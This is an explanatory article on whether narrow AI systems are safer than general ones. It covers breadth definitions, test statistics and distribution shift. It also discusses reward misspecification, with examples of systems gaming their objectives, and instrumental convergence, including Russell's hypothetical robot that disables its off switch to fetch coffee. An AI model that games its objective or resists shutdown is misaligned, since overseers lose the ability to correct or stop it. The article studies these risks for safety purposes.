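# Narrow and general AI: does a bounded domain make a system safer?

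## What makes an AI system narrow or general?

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI) does one task or a small family of related tasks. General-purpose AI does many different kinds of task, including some that its developers did not foresee. The standard example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue had one goal, winning, and one kind of output, a legal chess move. According to *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* (Communications of the ACM), it could not move the pieces on a physical board, so a person had to do it. ChatGPT, a general-purpose system, can summarise a contract, write a computer program or plan a trip.

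Many AI safety researchers regard systems like Deep Blue as the safer kind. Their main concern is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and a chess computer is unlikely to cause it. Deep Blue had a narrow goal, could only choose chess moves, had no skill outside chess, and relied on a person to carry out its moves. Any of these properties might explain why it was safe, and other systems have some of them but not all.

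### The basic terms

An AI model is a program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a chess position into a move or a question into an answer. Most current models are neural networks, which consist largely of a huge set of numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them so that the outputs score better on a rule called the objective, or goal function. For a program that learns chess or Go, the objective is usually just to win. Deep Blue had an objective too, in the sense that its engineers built it to win.

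A system combines one or more models with the other parts that make them useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's products as an example. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Developers can also change a model after its main training by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For instance, they might fine-tune a model on radiological images so that it can help read scans.

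A system's action space is the set of things it can do. For a chess program these are the legal moves, while a program that controls a computer can do nearly anything the computer can. A system's domain is the part of the world, or the artificial setting, in which its makers intend it to work.

An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions to reach a goal. Deep Blue fits that definition, though most people now use "agent" to mean a language model (a model that produces text) with tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving each step. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) describes a spectrum from passive tools, which supply information and leave the acting to the user, to autonomous agents.

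### Four kinds of breadth

A system can be broad or narrow in its objective, action space, competence (how much it knows and can do) and autonomy. The four often go together, but they don't have to.

| System | Objective | Action space | Competence | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Win at chess | Legal moves | Chess only, at champion level | Picks its own moves; a person carries them out |
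| Protein-structure predictor | Predict a molecule's shape | Output a structure | Very high, in one science | Almost none: a scientist starts each run |
| Robotic lawn mower | Cut the grass | Drive, turn, cut | Very low | High |
| Self-driving car | Reach the destination safely | Steer, brake, accelerate | High, on roads | High |
| Chatbot without tools | Whatever the user asks | Write text | Wide | Low |
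| Language-model agent with a computer | Whatever the user asks | Almost anything a computer can do | Wide | High, if its permissions allow |

The lawn mower and the protein predictor are nearly opposite in autonomy and skill. The mower works unsupervised for hours but has almost no skill. The predictor does in one run what might take a laboratory months, but then does nothing until a scientist gives it another molecule.

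A self-driving car is harder to classify. Steering, braking and accelerating make up nearly all of its action space, and its operators restrict where it may drive. Within that domain it needs fairly wide competence, because roads contain pedestrians, roadworks and bad weather. Although the car can take only a few kinds of action, any of them can kill someone, so the breadth of a system's action space doesn't show how much damage it can cause.

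A chatbot's competence is much broader than its training objective. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and some people call language models narrow for that reason. Aguirre considers this misleading, because predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the training produces a surprisingly general system. In use, a chatbot also takes its goal from the user, whereas a Go program pursues exactly what its training rewarded.

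A chatbot without tools can only produce text. If a developer gives the same model a browser and a command line, it can take far more kinds of action, even though its weights have not changed. The range of tasks an AI system can do well therefore depends mostly on the model, while the range of actions it can take depends mostly on the system around the model, which someone can change in an afternoon. Text alone can still have large effects if a person follows the chatbot's advice or runs its code, but that person at least has a chance to refuse.

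### A formal measure of general intelligence

The best-known attempt to define breadth of competence mathematically is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It informally defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that an agent can interact with and that gives it rewards. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The actions are the guesses 0, 1 and 2, the observation is how the coins fall, and the reward is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. An agent that can also detect biased coins and change its guess accordingly will do well in more versions of the game. Chess fits the same scheme, with moves as actions and a reward for winning.

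The measure scores an agent on all such environments at once:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, which Legg and Hutter define purely by its behaviour, as the probability of each possible next action given everything that has happened so far. The environment, $\mu$, likewise gives the probability of each next observation and reward. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is agent $\pi$'s expected total reward in environment $\mu$. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which keeps the values finite. $E$ is the set of all such environments whose probabilities a computer could in principle calculate. The sign $\sum$ adds up the results over all of them, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the final score, the agent's "universal intelligence".

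The remaining factor, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, is a weight. $E$ contains infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight, and Legg and Hutter give more to the simpler ones. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string itself can produce it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth.

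The justification is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but intelligence tests count 10 as correct. Legg and Hutter take this as a sign that preferring simplicity is part of what people mean by intelligence.

Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it does extremely well only at chess, which is complicated enough to carry little weight, and does badly in every other environment. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learning program that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions, picks the best-looking action nine times in ten and otherwise tries something at random. That program would be hopeless at chess, but it ranks above Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any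 environment. Legg and Hutter also point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

The formula does not measure breadth of action. An action is a symbol from a finite list, such as "left" or "right", and the environment determines its effect. An agent gets the same score whether it is moving a counter on a screen or opening valves in a chemical plant, because the score sums over all possible environments, regardless of which one the agent is actually connected to. Nor does the formula measure breadth of objective, since each environment sets its own goal through its rewards and every agent has the same aim of collecting them. It also leaves out independence, since no one in the scheme approves actions before they take effect. A high $\Upsilon$ means that a system would be competent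 in many settings, whether or not it can reach them.

Even as a measure of competence, it has critics. Nobody can compute it exactly, because $K$ is not computable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That objection matters because the weights decide what counts as general, and skill in the very simplest environments is of limited interest to someone worried about what a system might do with access to a bank account.

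### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre offers a looser account that is closer to the safety question. AGI normally stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at nearly all mental work. Aguirre instead uses the letters for autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at tasks). AGI in this sense combines high levels of all three, a combination that Aguirre thought only humans had in March 2025.

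Aguirre's diagram separates how good a system is from how many things it is good at, whereas the word "competence" covers both. The diagram is less detailed about the action space, which has no circle of its own. A chatbot and an agent that run on the same model differ mainly in autonomy on it, although the agent can also do far more things.

Aguirre also ties narrowness to predictability. People can predict that a top chess program will only play chess, even though they can't predict its every move, since anyone who could would be able to beat it. With a general-purpose model, even the range of possible behaviour is uncertain. Aguirre's example is GPT-4, which developed many abilities that its trainers neither predicted nor intended.

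In May 2026 more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their consensus document uses Aguirre's diagram to sort examples. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, has high intelligence in one domain but lacks autonomy and generality. A robotic lawn mower has high autonomy but lacks intelligence and generality. The group considers both easy to control. It also rates the loss-of-control risk as negligible for a hypothetical car that drives better than any human, because the car would have low generality despite its high autonomy and intelligence. The group considers systems that are high in all three properties the hardest to control or align (roughly, to make behave as intended).

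The group offers no test or calculation for its verdict on the car, so the verdict is best read as expert opinion. It covers only loss of control, and a car that people can stop at any time may still run someone over. The verdict also assumes that a car could outdrive every human without acquiring much competence outside driving. That seems plausible if engineers train the system on driving alone. It is less certain if they fine-tune a general model, which may keep its other abilities.

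### Where the definitions disagree

Widely used definitions disagree even about standard examples. Aguirre lists AlphaFold as narrow AI, alongside chess programs and image recognition. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, a later version, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt this kind of model to many ends. A model that predicts protein structure also helps to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind, and design cyclic peptides, which are short, ring-shaped chains of amino acids. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), stated the rule more explicitly, including any AI that can do a wide range of sufficiently distinct tasks, even if they all lie within one domain such as structural biology.

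Some of the disagreement over AlphaFold arises because sources refer to different versions. The Singapore document cites the 2021 version, while AlphaFold 3 covers diverse classes of molecules. The rest is about whether generality means handling many tasks or covering many domains. If it means covering many domains, AlphaFold 3 is still narrow, but the choice of label doesn't change how safe the system is.

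Another rule in the 2025 edition has larger consequences. If a developer adapts a general-purpose model to a narrower set of tasks, Bengio still counts the model, and any system that runs on it, as general-purpose. A shop's customer-service chatbot has a narrow purpose but may well run on a general-purpose model, in which case this definition classes it as general. That makes sense if we are worried about what a system could do under unusual conditions, but it is less helpful for describing what the chatbot does on an ordinary day.

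### Is human intelligence general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that treating the human mind as the model of generality, as discussions of general AI usually do, is a mistake. They say evolution equipped humans for the tasks that mattered to survival, which is why walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although chess is much easier for a computer. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, and writing a program that plays far better is no longer very hard. People feel general, on this view, because they cannot see their own blind spots.

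Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that the argument wrongly equates general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in all computable environments. They say a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

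They also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as a goal for the field, arguing that no system with finite resources could perform strongly across such a vast set of tasks. They support this with the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method works best on every problem. However, the theorem treats all problems as equally likely, while Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, so the theorem alone does not refute their measure.

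The dispute matters less for safety than for terminology. Humans may be specialists compared with the full range of computable problems, but their speciality includes persuading other people, running companies, writing software and making weapons. An AI with the same speciality would be general enough to cause concern. Goldfeder and colleagues more usefully suggest judging a system by how quickly it can learn new tasks. By that standard, a list of a system's current skills may understate how broad it is.

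Narrowness is a matter of degree, and it varies on several scales. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* treats its categories as points on continuous spectra. It classes MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games and video games, as general-purpose, even though MuZero only plays games. A system is narrow in the full sense if its objective, action space and competence all stay within one domain. Deep Blue meets this definition, and so does a robotic lawn mower, even if it runs unattended all day. A coding assistant that runs on a general model but answers questions about a single programming language has a narrow objective and broad competence. Its action space depends on whether it is allowed to run the code.

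## Why is a narrow system easier to specify and test?

Engineers usually make a machine safe by working out what could go wrong, designing against it and testing the result. All of this is easier when the machine does one job in one setting. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky say it is relatively easy to foresee the safety problems of an AI that operates only within a specific domain. They call handling a general AI "a qualitatively different class of problem" because it acts in many new contexts that nobody can predict.

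### Toasters, reactors and Deep Blue

A toaster is a simple example. Its designer imagines a slice of bread next to a heating element and works out what will happen. The purpose of making toast exists only in the designer's mind and isn't represented in the toaster, so if someone puts a cloth in the slot, it may catch fire. A nuclear reactor is far more complicated, but its engineers work in the same way. They list possible events, such as a valve failing or the core heating up, and design the reactor so that none of them leads to a catastrophe. In both cases the designers specify safe behaviour locally, by deciding what the machine should do in each situation they have foreseen.

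Deep Blue's programmers could not enter a good move for every chess position, because there are far too many positions. Even if they had, the program would have played no better than they did, and none of them could have beaten Kasparov. They therefore gave up predicting individual moves and predicted, correctly, only that the moves would tend to steer the game towards a win, as the rules of chess define it.

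This makes Deep Blue a middle case between the toaster and a general AI. Its moves were unpredictable, but its programmers knew every way a game could end. The rules of chess define a win, a loss and a draw exactly, and a short program can check that a move is legal. Even a very strange move could do no worse than lose the game.

Designers of a general AI have no such list of outcomes. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the problem with describing how people feed themselves. People do millions of different things to get food, and no short description covers them all. Nobody can write down the right action for every situation a general AI might face, so its designers have to specify good behaviour by its results, for example as any action that does not result in harm to humans. This specification only works if the AI can predict the consequences of its actions. It also requires a definition of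 harm, and nobody has one as exact as the definition of checkmate. A mistake in that definition matters more when the AI has many kinds of action to choose from.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the designer to an engineer who promises that an aeroplane will be very safe but has no idea whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium. They think such a promise could still be justified, because an inspector might be able to verify that an AI searches for solutions people would consider ethical, even without knowing which solution it will find. But the inspector would have to establish what the AI is trying to do, which is much harder than checking whether a chess move is legal.

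### What a clean test proves

Testing can make up for some gaps in a specification, and simple statistics show how much. Suppose that a system fails with probability $p$ each time someone uses it. Testers run $n$ independent tests, drawn at random from the conditions in which people will use the system, and see no failures. The chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. If a given value of $p$ would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, the testers can rule it out with 95% confidence. The highest value they cannot rule out is the solution of

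$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 clean tests, the testers can therefore say that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. It works well when there are more than 30 tests or operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can rule out only a risk above about 3%.

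In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI safety tests. Ruling out a 1% rate of harmful answers takes 299 prompts with no harmful answer, and AdvBench, a public test set, has 520. But a set of that size is nearly useless for rarer harms. A clean run on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely if a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts as if it does so once in 2,000, so it barely helps testers tell the two rates apart.

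Driving requires far more evidence because serious failures must be so rare. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) starts from a target of about seven failures per billion miles and adds a safety factor of two, which brings the requirement to 844 million miles without a failure. Waymo's taxis had covered about 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

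### When the conditions change

The $3/n$ bound holds only for the conditions that the tests came from. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, make this explicit for self-driving cars. Written as a sum, their definition of the failure probability is

$$\theta = \sum_{x} Op(x)\,F(x).$$

Here $x$ is a scenario, such as a cyclist turning in front of the car in heavy rain. $Op(x)$ is the share of real driving made up of that scenario, and $F(x)$ is 1 if the car fails in it and 0 if it doesn't. If $Op$ changes, so does $\theta$, even though the car is the same.

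Suppose a car fails in one out of every 50 wet-night scenarios and never fails otherwise. If wet nights make up 1% of the test scenarios, its failure rate is 0.02%, and it has a 55% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. If it does, the testers conclude, correctly, that the rate is below 0.1%. If the operator then moves the car to a city where wet nights make up 30% of the driving, the rate rises to 0.6%, six times the testers' bound.

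Old evidence keeps some value after such a change, but perhaps not much. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven through the winter without a failure and stays in the same city for the summer. In its numerical example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving but only 9% of summer driving, and the safety assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Yet 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 failure-free summer ones. The calculation is deliberately cautious, since it uses the least favourable prior beliefs that fit the assessor's assumptions. More winter data has less and less effect, because those assumptions limit how much confidence the winter record can provide.

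Waymo's reported crash rate also varies by city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* counts 134 reported crashes in Phoenix between June 2025 and April 2026 and 254 in San Francisco. Dividing these by the paper's mileage estimates gives about three crashes per million miles in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. The mileage estimates are rough, and a reported crash may not have been serious or the car's fault. Still, the Phoenix rate would have been a poor predictor of the rate in San Francisco.

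*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) shows the same effect in a robot-control experiment. The method aims to keep safety violations below 5% by letting a robot decline to act when none of its options looks safe enough. The limit held under four moderate changes in conditions. When the experimenters pushed one parameter beyond the range used for calibration, the median violation rate rose gradually, reaching 8.7% and then 11.2% as the parameter moved further out.

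For a general system, $Op(x)$ is never settled, because users choose the tasks and the mix changes whenever they think of a new use or a developer adds a tool. Testers can write thousands of prompts, but the resulting bound covers only uses that resemble those prompts. One of Kaur's conditions for any safety evaluation is therefore that test inputs match real use.

As one remedy, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes defining operating conditions, an idea borrowed from driving, and assessing risk separately for each application of a general model. The $3/n$ rule would then work again, but bounding the failure rate at 0.1% in each of 100 applications would take 300,000 tests without a failure, and each new application would need another 3,000.

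Being confident in many bounds at once requires even more examples. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a method for deciding when to trust an image classifier, accounts for 315 candidate tests, so it needs 171 examples without an error to certify an error rate below 5%. A single test would need 59. The method offers no guarantee if the images change in arbitrary ways.

In practice, organisations may not do this work. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, points out that organisations can use a general model without the task-by-task measurement that building a narrow tool required.

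### Is "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron?

System safety is a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from the interaction of software, hardware, people and organisations. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, uses it to criticise the first International AI Safety Report, in which Bengio suggested that safety-engineering methods could help to assess general-purpose AI. Dobbe agrees that the methods are valuable but concludes that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

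The argument starts from the claim that safety is a property of a whole system in its setting, never of a model alone. A single component can be reliable, but reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. An accurate face-recognition system can do great harm if a government uses it to persecute a minority. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, yet flying remains safe because crews get fresh measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. If safety depends on the setting, a developer who doesn't know the setting can't establish that a model is safe.

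Dobbe also cites what the safety engineer Nancy Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can do, but software has few physical limits, so developers keep adding functions until nobody understands what the program should or should not do. Dobbe regards large generative models as the extreme case. Companies build products on models they didn't develop and whose inner workings nobody fully understands. For many safety-critical uses, Dobbe recommends simpler models that engineers can analyse.

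The word "oxymoron" is stronger than Dobbe's argument supports. The argument rules out calling a general model safe for every purpose, but it leaves open whether a particular hospital could use one safely for a particular task, with suitable checks. The examples also apply to narrow AI, since face recognition and weather forecasting are both narrow. Face recognition is dangerous when misused, while weather forecasting is tolerable despite its errors. The advantage of a narrow system is that its developers are more likely to know the setting where it will be used.

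### The case for specialisation

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues for narrow systems on grounds of computer security. Programmers divide large software into modules with one well-defined job each, so they can test each module separately and sometimes prove it correct. One example is SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short digital fingerprint. Because it does nothing else, researchers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and almost all complex software now relies on it.

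A well-defined job also makes it clear what access a module needs. An AI model that only processes the data it receives doesn't need access to the internet, the file system or the webcam. If its owner withholds that access, an attacker who takes over the model doesn't get it either. The attacker could still do harm through the model's output if a person or another program acts on it without checking it.

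El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that general models are easier to attack. A model that accepts long inputs can adapt to more purposes, but it also gives attackers more room for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules. Training on a wide mix of web pages makes malicious data harder to spot. They also argue that a model becomes more vulnerable as its number of parameters grows, but a narrow model can be large too. They call a system specialised if outsiders can ask it to do only a few well-specified tasks, however complex it is inside. Much of their case therefore supports a narrow interface, which a company could put in front of a general model.

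El-Mhamdi and colleagues also acknowledge arguments on the other side. Stein's paradox is the statistical result that combining data when estimating three or more quantities can reduce the expected total error, even if the quantities are unrelated. This favours learning from everything at once, although they reply that doing so takes more computing power and lets bad data from one source affect all the results. Too much specialisation can also leave a tool useless outside the exact setting it was made for.

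El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that some narrow tasks, such as translation and content moderation, are hard to specify. A full description of a good translation might take more than a million lines of code, and people disagree about which posts a moderator should remove. For such tasks, they suggest specifying who decides and by what procedure, much as a constitution sets out how to change the law. Narrowing a task therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can specify it. Chess is easy to specify because its rules are exact, but most narrow jobs outside games have no such rules.

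### Narrow systems and unfamiliar inputs

A self-driving car has a narrow task, but nobody can list everything that might happen on a road. Zhao and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every scenario even within a car's approved operating conditions, because there are too many combinations. Even after extensive testing, testers can't know the remaining risk unless they also know how often each scenario occurs. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) finds that experts can define operating conditions well for well-understood systems but struggle with complex real-world ones.

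Some faults are so rare that testers are unlikely to find them. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of operation.

A narrow system can create its own unfamiliar conditions. Grid operators need to know whether the loss of any one component would overload the remaining power lines, and a fast AI model can screen the possibilities. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) explains that a safety certificate based on past data can fail because the automatic controller changes how the grid runs, so the grid no longer resembles that data. The paper proposes using the AI model only to choose which cases to verify, and basing the safety decision on the verification itself.

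If surprises are unavoidable, broad knowledge might help a system handle them. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves an idealised version of this claim. A specialist can ignore distinctions that don't matter for its own task. A chess program, for example, doesn't need to distinguish a wooden board from a plastic one. If the specialist later needs a distinction it has dropped, it will do worse than an ideal generalist, which keeps them all and still matches each specialist on that specialist's task. The theorem assumes that the generalist predicts as well as possible on every task in its training mix, which real models don't do.

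The best direct comparison comes from medicine. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models that process both images and text on 12 medical datasets. The specialist models had trained mainly on medical material, and the generalists mostly on ordinary images and text. The models had to diagnose disease from images and answer questions about them.

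Without further training, the specialists did better than the generalists at answering questions, by about seven percentage points. They were also slightly better at diagnosis, but that difference could have been due to chance. Zhong and colleagues then fine-tuned both groups on types of image that were rare or absent in the specialists' original training. After that, the generalists did better at answering questions by six points, which was just statistically significant, and at diagnosis by about five points, which could have been due to chance.

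This supports general models less than it first appears to. Both groups had received examples of the new image types before the test, so the comparison measures how well a model adapts to a new area. A deployed system gets no such preparation for unfamiliar inputs. The results without fine-tuning are closer to that situation, and in them the specialists kept their advantage in answering questions even on some unfamiliar image types. Zhong and colleagues also measured only accuracy, not whether the models' confidence dropped when they were likely to be wrong.

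*nnFoundation* (2026) compares models for 3D medical scans that had broad prior training with models of the same design trained from scratch. On unfamiliar data, one design kept 88% of its usual accuracy with broad training and 85% without it, while a second kept 89% and 78%. With only seven pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, the uncertainty ranges overlap. An advantage from broad training is plausible, but it doesn't require a fully general system, because a model can learn from a wide range of scans and still only analyse scans.

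*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) acknowledges that no training process, however broad, can cover every situation a robot may meet in the open world. *Assured autonomy* (2025) says that generative models learn to produce likely continuations of familiar patterns, and that nothing in this training ensures they stay within hard limits when several rare problems occur together. A general model may give a sensible answer to a strange input more often than a specialized model does, but its operators still can't say how often it will fail.

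The owner of a narrow system can also prepare for surprises by deciding when the system should stop. An image classifier can pass doubtful cases to a person, and a driverless taxi can pull over when the weather is outside its approved conditions. Such a rule requires a description of normal use that a machine can check, and that description is much easier to write for a taxi than for an assistant that accepts any request.

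## Why does a wider choice of actions make a wrong goal more dangerous?

Designers sometimes reward the wrong thing, whether their system is narrow or general. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a program whose objective was to minimise the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and which learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and its designers rewarded it for the height of the red brick. It learned to stand the red brick on end. Neither mistake did any harm, since one program could only move around a simulated garden and the other could only move bricks.

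The same mistake in a goal matters more when a system can do more. A wider choice of actions is more likely to include one that scores well but that the designers would never have wanted. It may also include ways to stop people from correcting the mistake.

### More options, more problems

Arbital's *Context disaster* imagines an AI whose goal of making people smile stays the same as its options grow. While the AI is weak, it can only produce smiles by doing its assigned tasks well, as its programmers intended. Once it controls some simple robots, it can also tickle people. Later it learns enough about people to give them heroin, and with advanced enough technology it could fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

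Yudkowsky's name for this is "more options, more problems", and the article also states it as a formula. Let $U$ be the system's objective and $V$ the value that people really place on the outcome, where zero is the value of never running the system at all. A policy, $\pi$, is a plan for what to do in each situation. $\Pi_1$ is a small set of policies, and $\Pi_2$ is a larger set that becomes available later. In slightly simplified form, the system chooses

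$$\pi_1 = \underset{\pi \in \Pi_1}{\operatorname{arg\,max}}\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi], \qquad \pi_2 = \underset{\pi \in \Pi_2}{\operatorname{arg\,max}}\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi],$$

and the problem arises when

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_1] > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_2] < 0.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the expected value, and "arg max" means the policy with the highest expected score. The highest-scoring policy in the small set is good for people, but the highest-scoring policy in the larger set is worse for them than having no system.

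The sets include only policies that the system can devise and carry out, so they can grow when someone gives the system new tools or when it becomes more competent. A more competent chess program finds better moves, but the rules still limit it to legal ones.

A small example shows how little warning there may be. Suppose a system has three options, A, B and C, and later gains a fourth, D.

| Option | Score on the objective | True worth |
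|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D (added later) | 20 | −50 |

With only the first three options, the system picks B, which is actually the best. The objective scores B one point too high, but this doesn't change the choice, so testers would see the system choose correctly every time. When D becomes available, the system picks it, and the result is 56 points worse than with B. The objective had the same flaw before D was added, but none of the first three options exposed it.

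Designers who discover D can forbid it, but the system will then choose whichever remaining option scores highest. If another option scores 19 and is worth −40, the system will pick that. In Arbital's story, the programmers stop the AI from tickling people, and the AI later discovers heroin. Forbidding one bad option fixes the problem only if the designers can find and forbid all the others.

If the objective is correct and the system predicts the consequences of its actions correctly, extra options do no harm. An option worth −50 will also score −50, so the system will ignore it, and adding options can't make the best one worse. A narrow action space therefore protects against misspecified objectives, but it also excludes good options that nobody has thought of. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, expects general-purpose AI to bring far greater benefits than a collection of narrow systems.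 Russell estimates that raising everyone in the world to a respectable standard of living would be worth about $13.5 quadrillion in today's money.

### How much does the number of options matter?

Choosing among many options can be misleading even if the objective has no systematic flaw. Suppose that all the options are equally good, but each one's score contains a random error. The errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. An option chosen at random would have an error of zero on average. But the system chooses the option with the highest score, and because the options are equally good, that is the one with the largest error.

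| Number of options | Expected error in the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

When a system picks the option it rates highest, it tends to pick one it has overrated, and the expected error grows with the number of options. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Arbital uses the name "Goodhart's Curse" for the version in which an AI's objective is an imperfect copy of what people value. The error grows slowly, at roughly the square root of $2\ln n$ for $n$ equally good options whose rating errors are independent and normally distributed. A million options produce only about three times as much error as ten.

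In this example every option is equally good, so the chosen one is worse than its score suggested but no worse than the alternatives. If the options differ in value, having more of them can still help. Suppose true value follows a bell curve with the same spread as the errors. On average, half of the winner's score then reflects true value. The winner of ten options is about 1.1 standard deviations better than the average option, and the winner of a million is about 3.4 better.

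Adding new kinds of options is more dangerous than adding more familiar ones, because the objective may be much less accurate for the new kinds. Suppose a system has 1,000 familiar options, each actually worth 0, with errors of the size described above. The highest score among them will be about 3.2. Someone then adds ten unfamiliar options, each actually worth −5. The designers didn't consider these options when they wrote the objective, so the errors in these options' scores are ten times as large. The highest score among the ten will average about 10, and the system will choose one of them about 90% of the time.

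A few unfamiliar actions can therefore do more damage than many familiar ones. By this reasoning, giving a chess program an internet connection is much riskier than giving it a larger board, even though the larger board may add far more possible moves.

### The robot that fetches coffee

Some actions are useful for almost any goal. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to take some of the same steps. These steps serve instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve something else. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the usual examples, including staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, and gaining resources, information and intelligence. A system whose goal is to make paperclips can't make them after someone switches it off, and it will make fewer if someone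 changes its goal to minimising their number.

The best-known illustration comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. His Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* describes a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch.

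Suppose the robot will fetch the coffee unless someone switches it off on the way, which happens with probability $q$. Its chance of success is $1-q$ if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first. Since the robot's only objective is to fetch the coffee, disabling the switch is the better plan whenever $q$ is above zero, even if the robot has no fear of death or desire for power.

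The robot does need two things that a chess program lacks: a model of the world that includes the switch and the people who might press it, and the ability to affect them. A coffee machine with a timer has neither, although its goal is much the same. A narrow goal is therefore not enough to make a system safe.

Several leading researchers argued about this example on Facebook in 2019, in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Yann LeCun, who then led Facebook's AI research, replied that nobody sensible would build such a robot without safeguards in its objective, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. LeCun is right that one extra term is enough in the simple version of the problem. If fetching the coffee is worth 1 point and $q$ is 1%, any penalty above 0.01 points for touching the switch stops the robot from touching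 it.

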